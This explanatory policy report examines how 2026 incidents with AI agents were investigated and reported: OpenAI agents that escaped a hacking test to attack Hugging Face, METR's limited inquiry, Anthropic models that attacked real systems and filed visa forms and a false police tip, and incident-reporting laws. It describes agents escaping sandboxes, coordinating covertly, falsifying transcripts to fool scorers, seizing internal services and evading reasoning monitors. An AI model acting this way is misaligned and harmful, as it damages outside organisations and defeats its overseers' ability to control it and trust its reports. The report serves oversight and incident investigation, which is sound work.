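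| Which models were they? | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model | About 95% the unreleased model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| When did it begin? | 9 July | 8 July, with related behaviour since May |
| What were they after? | Answers to the test | Mainly information about how the test was scored (METR), or the answers (OpenAI) |

The number of agents affects the remedy. If only one agent had escaped, OpenAI might have focused on strengthening the test environment and watching each agent more closely. Because 700 agents cooperated, it also had to search for communication between agents it believed were isolated. Anyone who had written full recommendations in July would probably have missed the need for that search.

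The two August reports still disagreed about the motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR thought most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood member of the team, reports that the agents already had a way to produce the correct answer to any task, which they had developed within four hours. But they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had got the answer.

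The disagreement between OpenAI and METR may be smaller than it looks. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' records. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 and the solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. It did not see OpenAI's report before both came out, so neither side could explain the difference.

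METR also addressed a dispute, running since July, over whether the AI had followed its instructions. It found that the prompt told the agents to solve each task in one specified way, and that many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. An expert had told WNYC that the AI had not gone rogue, because it had followed the instructions in its prompt. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report left out the prompt, so the public learned about these instructions from the outside inquiry.

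### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms on 29 July, the day the investigators arrived. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood would spend two days at OpenAI and answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and were any of them meant for release?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
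- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period, 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the messages in May and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The terms also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate.

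METR was free to describe these terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the rest. METR also changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after OpenAI commented on the drafts. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it.

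METR took no payment. Its investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to the model either.

### Why two days became six

The investigators went back to OpenAI twice because they did not have enough evidence to finish. Most of the evidence consisted of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

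| Visit | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts, then 200 more; all the message-board entries, late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | The same transcripts, with explanations of how OpenAI had chosen them | Approximate times for the agents' actions, and signs that most of the activity was missing |
| 15 and 16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had | A nearly complete record of the message board, and the discovery that agents had falsified some transcripts |

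On 3 August METR asked for a broader set of transcripts, but said it could publish sooner without it if it explained what was missing. OpenAI chose the faster option. During the second visit, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were. They took 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then collected the broader set and invited the investigators back.

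With the new transcripts, METR repeated the test on another 100 messages. It traced 93 to a specific action and believed six more came from agents in its data. The test is useful when a company selects an investigator's evidence, because it measures how much is missing without access to everything. It worked here because METR had the message board as a separate record to compare with the transcripts.

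An earlier report would have contained errors as well as gaps. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators thought a label appearing throughout the messages was the name of a phase in the agents' work. It was actually the name of an agent, usually the one that coordinated much of the cheating.

The investigators also had to allow for tampering by the agents. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false records of what an agent had done. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer. But METR could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the system to edit or delete messages, though METR thought it unlikely that they had changed much.

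### Using AI to read the evidence

There were about 1,300 transcripts, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens of ordinary English is roughly 750,000 words, so one transcript could take a person weeks to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack.

The investigators had Sol search every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people or alert them. Sol rated the examples it found, and other copies of Sol then summarised the highest-rated ones. The investigators also read selected passages themselves. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. Sol's safeguards against hacking at first interfered with the analysis, so OpenAI also gave them a version without those safeguards.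 An outside team with an ordinary account might not have been able to do the same work.

METR estimated that its use of Sol, which OpenAI provided free of charge, was worth about $400,000, or about $67,000 per day on site. The researchers warned that depending on AI could weaken their investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

Some of Sol's mistakes were ordinary. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis but often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

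Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, which was more worrying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and gave it an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had been.

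This weakness affects some findings more than others. The count of agents on the message board depends largely on text searches, and OpenAI's records confirmed a sample of METR's estimated times. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people depends much more on Sol's judgement, because Sol carried out the search. METR acknowledges that the search could have missed stronger examples.

A second model, preferably from another developer, could have repeated the most sensitive searches. Any biases it had would have been less likely to match Sol's. OpenAI would probably not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model on its own computers.

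Despite these problems, METR judged that an investigation like this would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. The investigators submitted the draft based on the larger set of transcripts on 19 August, four days after receiving them. They already had methods from the earlier visits, but four days was still very short for so much evidence. AI made the analysis much faster but the results less certain, and the investigators did not have enough time to check them.

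### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics thought the team was too small and its questions too narrow. OpenAI had chosen the dates the inquiry covered, which left out the agents' takeover of its own systems. The investigators could not experiment on the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, and had to rely on the model responsible for most of the rest. OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite METR back after another incident. Some critics concluded that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, and that OpenAI was getting good publicity without real scrutiny. One wanted AI companies to give investigators the access and editorial freedom that the NTSB has, and to be required to do so by law if necessary.

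METR concedes much of this. In its report, it lists the excluded subjects and warns readers about Sol. It also admits that the investigators' worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. The investigators still stand by their conclusions. They argue that bringing in outside researchers early is very valuable, that OpenAI answered their questions openly and provided more data when asked, and that this sets a strong precedent.

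The published report gives some support to both sides. It contradicts OpenAI's account of the agents' motives and describes conduct embarrassing to the company, so OpenAI does not seem to have controlled its main conclusions. One of the investigators also called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last, in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

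OpenAI controlled the subject of METR's investigation. The NTSB also relies on the parties to its investigations for evidence, but it decides what to investigate and what to publish. METR could not make either decision alone. Its report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but little evidence about whether OpenAI managed the risk properly.

OpenAI's own report covers some of the missing subjects. The company found that cheating, probing of computer systems and serious unauthorised communication all increased during the unreleased model's training, which in some cases had rewarded the model for getting round its restrictions. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In a new test, the standard instructions and software of OpenAI's public products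 reduced attempts to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100.

The terms prevented METR from checking these important findings about training and safeguards. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of what caused the incident, as it had after the GPT-4o update.

### METR's proposal for a fuller investigation

On 28 July, the day before its investigators arrived at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing those investigations. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

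A full investigation would establish what the agents did and why, trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge whether the company's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. Investigators could publish the basic facts sooner by starting with a narrower investigation. The August inquiry took this narrower form, and the table compares it with a full investigation.

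| A full investigation, as METR proposed it | The August inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Study complete transcripts or test environments | Had a little over 90% of the message-board activity for one week |
| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers in depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
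| Ideally, retrain without parts of the data to see what changes | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned remedies address the causes | Out of scope |

The proposal resembles the staged investigation of the Washington collision. METR estimates that the full version would take weeks or months, much less than the year the NTSB took. This is only an estimate, though. The narrow inquiry alone took four weeks, and retraining a large model without some of its data could be slow and expensive.

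A staged investigation needs someone to carry out the later stage. The NTSB must keep investigating after its preliminary report, but METR had no power to return to OpenAI with more questions. If a company can end an inquiry once the basic facts are out, a quick inquiry may take the place of a full one.

### What a rapid-response team could speed up

The time from the start of the intrusion to METR's report divides as follows:

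| Delay | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11 to 20 July | 9 |
| Notification | 20 to 21 July | 1 |
| Access | 21 to 29 July | 8 |
| Analysis | 29 July to 19 August | 21 |
| Review | 19 to 26 August | 7 |

The total is 46 days, five more than the NTSB took to publish its preliminary report on the Washington collision. The notification figure is based on the assumption that METR learned of the incident from OpenAI's public account. The analysis figure includes a long wait for evidence, because METR did not receive the larger set of transcripts until 15 August. It also includes five days in which OpenAI was reviewing the second draft.

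A permanent team with terms agreed in advance could have avoided most of the eight-day wait for investigators, and might also have protected evidence. OpenAI began wiping and rebuilding the compromised machines soon after finding them, with good reason, since agents had taken control of them. Investigators on site by 21 July could have checked what the company was preserving.

The right to choose their evidence would probably have saved the three investigators more time. They arrived quickly, but for two visits they worked from transcripts that covered less than a third of the activity. If they had received the larger set on 29 July, they could perhaps have finished about two weeks earlier. Arriving within hours may save little time if a team must then negotiate for each set of records.

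A rapid-response team also can't start until someone recognises an incident. OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicating without permission in May and had twice investigated the agents' attacks on internal systems by 5 July. If the company had been required to report those events to an outside team, investigators might have arrived before the agents reached Hugging Face. Such a team would need to respond to near misses, so it would need a way to choose among many minor incidents.

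### The models involved

On 26 August, OpenAI's newest flagship was still GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released on 9 July while other copies of the model were taking part in the hacking tests. The two reports therefore came out before any successor, as would be expected given the 46-day total and OpenAI's pace of about one flagship every 75 days. Findings about Sol could still help its users, although the copies in the tests ran without the public version's safeguards.

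OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days later, on 3 September. It had by then slowed its frontier development to strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The slowdown is hard to see in the release dates, because Astra came 56 days after Sol, which is less than OpenAI's median interval between releases. Without the slowdown, OpenAI might have released Astra sooner.

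The unreleased model was not part of this sequence. OpenAI had built it for research, to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and did not intend to release it. By 23 July the company had shut down all work involving the model's family and locked away the weights, although it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It also stopped training and running models derived from the main model.

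Most users could not use this model, so a finding specific to that version had no practical value to them, even on the day of the intrusion. The findings that mattered to them were about training methods that OpenAI might use again. METR could not examine whether the model had contributed indirectly to public models, for example by generating their training data.

Encrypting the model made it safer but prevented experiments that could have tested explanations of its behaviour. For instance, investigators could not give it solvable tasks to see whether it still looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI kept the weights, so it could still allow such tests in a secure setting, which would be impossible for a retired model whose developer had deleted it. An investigation board with legal powers could ask for a supervised experiment months later, even if OpenAI had released newer models by then.

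METR's inquiry covered events only up to 13 July, so it excluded the event most relevant to Astra, the next public model. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model regained administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. Before Astra's release, an outside investigator could have tested how much that difference mattered.

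## Anthropic's test incidents and the delay before disclosure

OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, helped by Hugging Face's public announcement. Anthropic had no such warning about its own models. During 2026, it disclosed several incidents in which models under test had acted on real websites and computer systems. Some of these incidents had happened months before Anthropic disclosed them.

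### The visa applications and the police tip

In one test, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). It filed 20 incomplete applications for non-immigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The department processed none of them.

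Anthropic publicly disclosed the applications on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). By then it had notified the agencies involved and briefed the White House. It is unclear when Anthropic first noticed the applications or when it told the State Department, but between 131 and 161 days passed from the first application to the public report. The August applications suggest that nobody had spotted the one in May, or at least that nobody had fixed the test. Fixing it after the May application might have prevented the other 19.

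Another incident in the same report has clearer dates. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

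Anthropic found Claude's false tip in late September while rechecking test results, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, two days before it told the public (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip because their website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They found it in the site's records once they knew to look.

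The public report came 83 days after the tip, and for roughly the first 70 of those days nobody at Anthropic knew that anything had happened. Even if Anthropic had called investigators as soon as it noticed, they would have arrived about ten weeks after the event.

### Unauthorised access during security tests

Anthropic considers those incidents much less severe than four others, in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened in tests of hacking ability built by the same outside company. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated network and was told it had no internet access. A configuration error had given the models internet access, and they attacked real systems. In one case, a model obtained several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, a model published harmful software that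 ran on 15 real systems.

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic noticed | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Jan 2026 | Aug | by 9 Sep | 9 Sep |
| Access by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal-only model (three incidents) | from Apr | 23 to 24 Jul | from 27 Jul | 30 Jul |
| Visa applications | May and Aug | by 9 Oct | by 9 Oct | 9 Oct |
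| False police tip | 18 Jul | late Sep | 7 Oct | 9 Oct |

OpenAI's preliminary account of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar behaviour. Anthropic began on 23 July, two days after the account was published, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched 141,006 test runs and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

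A search of about two days uncovered events that had gone unnoticed since as early as April. Nobody had looked for the evidence before, though it was not hard to find. In one run, the internal-only model had worked out that its target was real and stopped, without staff learning of it.

Anthropic published its account six days after identifying the incidents and at least 91 days after the earliest one, so a rapid-response team could have shortened the delay by at most six days. OpenAI's preliminary account made a much bigger difference because it led Anthropic to find its own incidents, though it came too late to help detect the intrusion it described. This is a good reason to publish early, even if the first account is incomplete.

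The quick search also missed the January incident. Anthropic's staff found it in August, while assembling records for an outside inquiry, in a set of test runs that the search had left out. A congressional letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that Anthropic had not said which period and models the 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents were the only ones.

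Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic reported on 9 September that the search had found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic found the police tip a few weeks later.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found another case in its own tests. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5, which AISI had deliberately given internet access, took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. AISI published its report on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed 80 days later.

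### Noticing sooner

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished. It admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring of internal agents had largely missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic paused some tests and built a classifier that watches for a model trying to leave its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

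These changes did not cover everything immediately, since 19 of the visa applications date from August. In October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

Better monitoring may still miss some incidents. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of the earlier incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and these monitors accepted this claim.

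### The models on sale when the public learned

The next table shows how many flagship releases Anthropic made between each event and its disclosure. Like the earlier table of releases, it leaves out Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

| Event | Newest flagship at the time | Newest flagship at disclosure | Releases in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| January access incident | Opus 4.5 | Fable 5.1 | 5 |
| Earliest April access incident | Opus 4.6 or 4.7 | Fable 5 | 2 or 3 |
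| First visa application, May | Opus 4.7 or 4.8 | Fable 5.1 | 2 or 3 |
| Police tip, 18 July | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | 1 |

Anthropic released four of the five flagships before it knew the January incident had happened, so an investigation board would have started several models behind.

Some of the models involved were still available to customers when Anthropic disclosed the incidents, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which will both remain available into 2027. Mythos 5, which *Anthropic's AI Model Launch* (Miller, 2026) describes as a limited version of Fable 5, had been out for less than two months when the public learned of its incident. Findings about these versions could still be useful, although the tests had run without the safeguards against hacking that protect Anthropic's general releases.

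Undetected incidents also weaken safety reviews done in the meantime. On 12 March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Neither METR nor Anthropic knew then that an early version of the model had gained access to outside systems during testing in January, though METR did suspect that some bad behaviour remained undetected.

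Anthropic made a similar comparison in May. It reported that reckless and destructive actions were substantially rarer in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7, without knowing that Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company.

### Reconstructing old events

Late detection damaged the evidence less than it might have, because Anthropic had kept detailed transcripts and the models themselves, and so could repeat parts of an incident months later. Its researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the original transcript, changed the information it was given, and checked whether it acted differently. METR had been unable to do this at OpenAI.

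These experiments overturned much of Anthropic's first account. On 30 July the company had written that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models believed they were in a simulation. By 9 September it thought two faults in the models had contributed: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task. Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

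In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat encouraged that the internal-only model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself. When the researchers restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance the first time. Opus 4.7 was easier to deter, and went ahead much less often when it had clues that the attack was unauthorised.

Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written, and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The first account was still worth publishing because it told the affected organisations and other developers what had happened, but it would have been a poor basis for recommendations. Fixing the test environment would not have changed the models' behaviour.

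The researchers also tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These results are much better evidence of whether the finding is out of date than the number of models released since. The fault had become less common but had not gone away, though the percentages themselves are less certain because a model may behave differently in a simulation than on the real internet.

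Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common in its models over time and that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it.

Companies can still investigate older incidents less thoroughly. By 9 September, Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of the January incident, which it had found later than the others. It also pointed out that the incident involved an early version of an older model, trained on a substantially different mix of tasks. Good records make a full reconstruction possible, but a company has less reason to do one for a model it has already replaced several times.

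### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four access incidents. The terms were much broader than those METR had accepted at OpenAI six weeks earlier:

| | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial time | Two days on site, later extended to six | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
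| Records | Transcripts from a fixed period | Transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents as well |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed in depth | Employees free to share confidential information |

Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. In July, when the two were still discussing terms, it had also mentioned letting METR run the relevant models. In October it gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems as Anthropic employees, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). This access should remove most of the waiting for evidence that slowed METR's work at OpenAI.

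METR's other recent work at Anthropic gives some idea of the possible limits on what it can publish. Anthropic could redact any passage of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) or veto its publication, but did neither. METR agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced a new policy on outside evaluators.

Two METR reports of 5 November had different terms. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose the removals and say whether any conclusion depended on the missing material. One of the reports, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore could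 not check much of the reasoning behind the report's main conclusions. A report on the access incidents might contain fewer trade secrets, though Anthropic would probably want to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered.

The other November report shows that a review can fall behind model releases even when there is no incident to detect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. It came out 113 days later, after Fable 5.1 was released and about four days before Fable 5.2 was.

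The eight weeks following the announcement of the incident inquiry ended on 4 November. On 23 November, about ten months after the January incident, METR's list of updates included no report from the inquiry. METR may still have published one, because the list also omits its August report on Hugging Face.

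## Reporting deadlines in law and proposals for mandatory investigations

METR's inquiries at OpenAI and Anthropic both depended on an invitation. No law required either company to let outsiders investigate, or set a deadline for an independent explanation of what had gone wrong. Most deadlines in AI incident laws are for the developer to notify a government office that an incident has happened. Lawmakers have been shortening these deadlines, although notification has so far been one of the shorter delays. It took one of the 46 days between the start of the Hugging Face intrusion and METR's report.

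### The deadlines

| Law or bill | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | In force since 1 January 2026 |
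| New York's RAISE Act | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious cybersecurity breaches | First report in 2 to 15 days, updates at least every four weeks, final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | The European Commission's AI Office | Act in force, code voluntary |
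| US FRONTIER bill | Unauthorised access to a model's weights, deception of the developer or loss of control, even if nobody is harmed | 72 hours | A new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department | Introduced on 23 July 2026, lapses on 3 January 2027 unless enacted |

California sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, a developer must report theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone. A harmless incident must be reported only if a model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

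New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Another firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, contrasts the act's 72-hour reporting deadline with California's 15 days. Judging by the list that IRMI, an insurance publisher, gives for New York, reports in both states would contain the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

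The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". More exact deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed to show that they comply. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also asks for a root cause analysis, so it comes closest to setting a deadline for an explanation. But the developer writes that analysis, and the final report isn't due until 60 days after the incident is resolved.

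Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER bill two days after OpenAI published its preliminary account of the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require developers to report an incident within 72 hours, down from 15 days in a discussion draft seven weeks earlier. The bill is somewhat unclear about what counts as loss of control, but a model that breaks out of its test environment would seem to qualify. It would also override the reporting rules in California and New York.

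The White House has so far relied on agreements and demands. In October 2026 it set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the task force's head may let the industry create its own body for safety standards. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The task force's 120-day clock would run out in about mid-February 2027. A demand for incident reports may quickly bring in information from companies that want good relations with the White House, but it is unclear what a company would risk by not reporting.

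### How the rules applied to the Hugging Face intrusion

California's law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state lawmakers that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The intrusion had not killed or injured anyone, nor had it caused close to a billion dollars in damage.

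That left only the rule on deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower than that, covering only evaluations designed to make the model deceive its developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion arguably did not apply, and METR found that some agents had falsified records of their work. But OpenAI could have replied that the falsified records did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and Snow's reading is probably easier to defend.

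The public would not have learned much if the reporting threshold had been lower. OpenAI would have had until 4 August, 15 days after it traced the intrusion to its agents, to send the state a short statement, and it had already published a fuller account on 21 July. These reports to the state are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The state's first annual summary of them, which must be anonymous and aggregated, is due on 1 January 2027.

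OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Under the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, the first report would have been due on 25 July. If OpenAI considered the incident resolved when it published its technical report on 26 August, its final report to the EU would have been due on 25 October, two months after METR's. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation, or require developers to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. The AI Act lets the Commission examine a model and appoint independent experts to help, but does not require it to do so after an incident.

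A shorter deadline could have made more difference for the events before the intrusion, which began on 11 July. OpenAI's staff knew of several warning signs by early July. The next table shows when reports on them would have been due if a law had covered near misses and had counted the deadline from when staff first saw each problem.

| What OpenAI's staff had found | Date | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
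|---|---|---|---|
| An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | about 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| A security alert traced to agents in a hacking test | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents in control of an internal software service | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| The intrusion into Hugging Face traced to OpenAI's agents | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

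The strongest argument for a 72-hour deadline is that reports on the events of 27 June and 5 July would have reached the government before the intrusion, while 15-day reports could have arrived after it began. However, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, so even a 72-hour report on the compromised service might have come a day too late to prevent this. Someone in government would also have had to understand the report within days and have the power to intervene.

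Shorter deadlines also don't speed up detection, because they run from when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic did not notice its January 2026 access incident until August. Even with a 72-hour deadline, its report would have come about seven months after the event.

### After a report arrives

In aviation, an operator must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, and the notification leads to an investigation. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services only has to review a developer's report, though it may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to. So a developer could meet the deadline with a few sentences written before it understood what had happened, and never have to explain the cause.

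The FRONTIER bill has a similar gap. The Commerce Department could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for 90. This emergency power would be comparable to the one the FAA used to ground the Boeing 737-9. But the office that received incident reports would have no power to demand documents or question staff, so it might have to rely only on what the developer chose to tell it when deciding whether a model was dangerous.

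Other officials can investigate under existing law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the OpenAI intrusion, and members of Congress demanded records with little success, according to Mission Local. At a House hearing on 2 December, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that such incidents result from people's decisions about how to set up and supervise a test. He wanted Congress to use existing laws and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could investigate AI companies for deceptive practices, Johnson reported.

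These investigations could obtain evidence that METR could not, but their purpose is to find legal violations. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to say as little as possible about the cause. Investigators may also find that nobody broke the law, because the main federal hacking statute requires intent and in many of the reported cases no person had asked the model to break into anything. An incident may therefore lead to no prosecution even if other developers could learn a great deal from it.

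Under the FRONTIER bill, roughly the five largest developers would each have to retain a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. California has passed one law setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and another creating a public registry of AI auditors. Independent auditors would already know a developer's systems when an incident happened, which could save an investigation days or weeks. But they might also have approved the safeguard that failed, so an investigation board would need to be able to examine the auditor's work as well as the developer's, much as the NTSB examined both Boeing and the FAA.

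### Proposals for independent investigations

GovAI makes the most direct proposal, recommending that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failures, someone would check that they had made the fixes, and the rest of the industry would learn the lessons. METR's inquiry at OpenAI lacked most of these elements.

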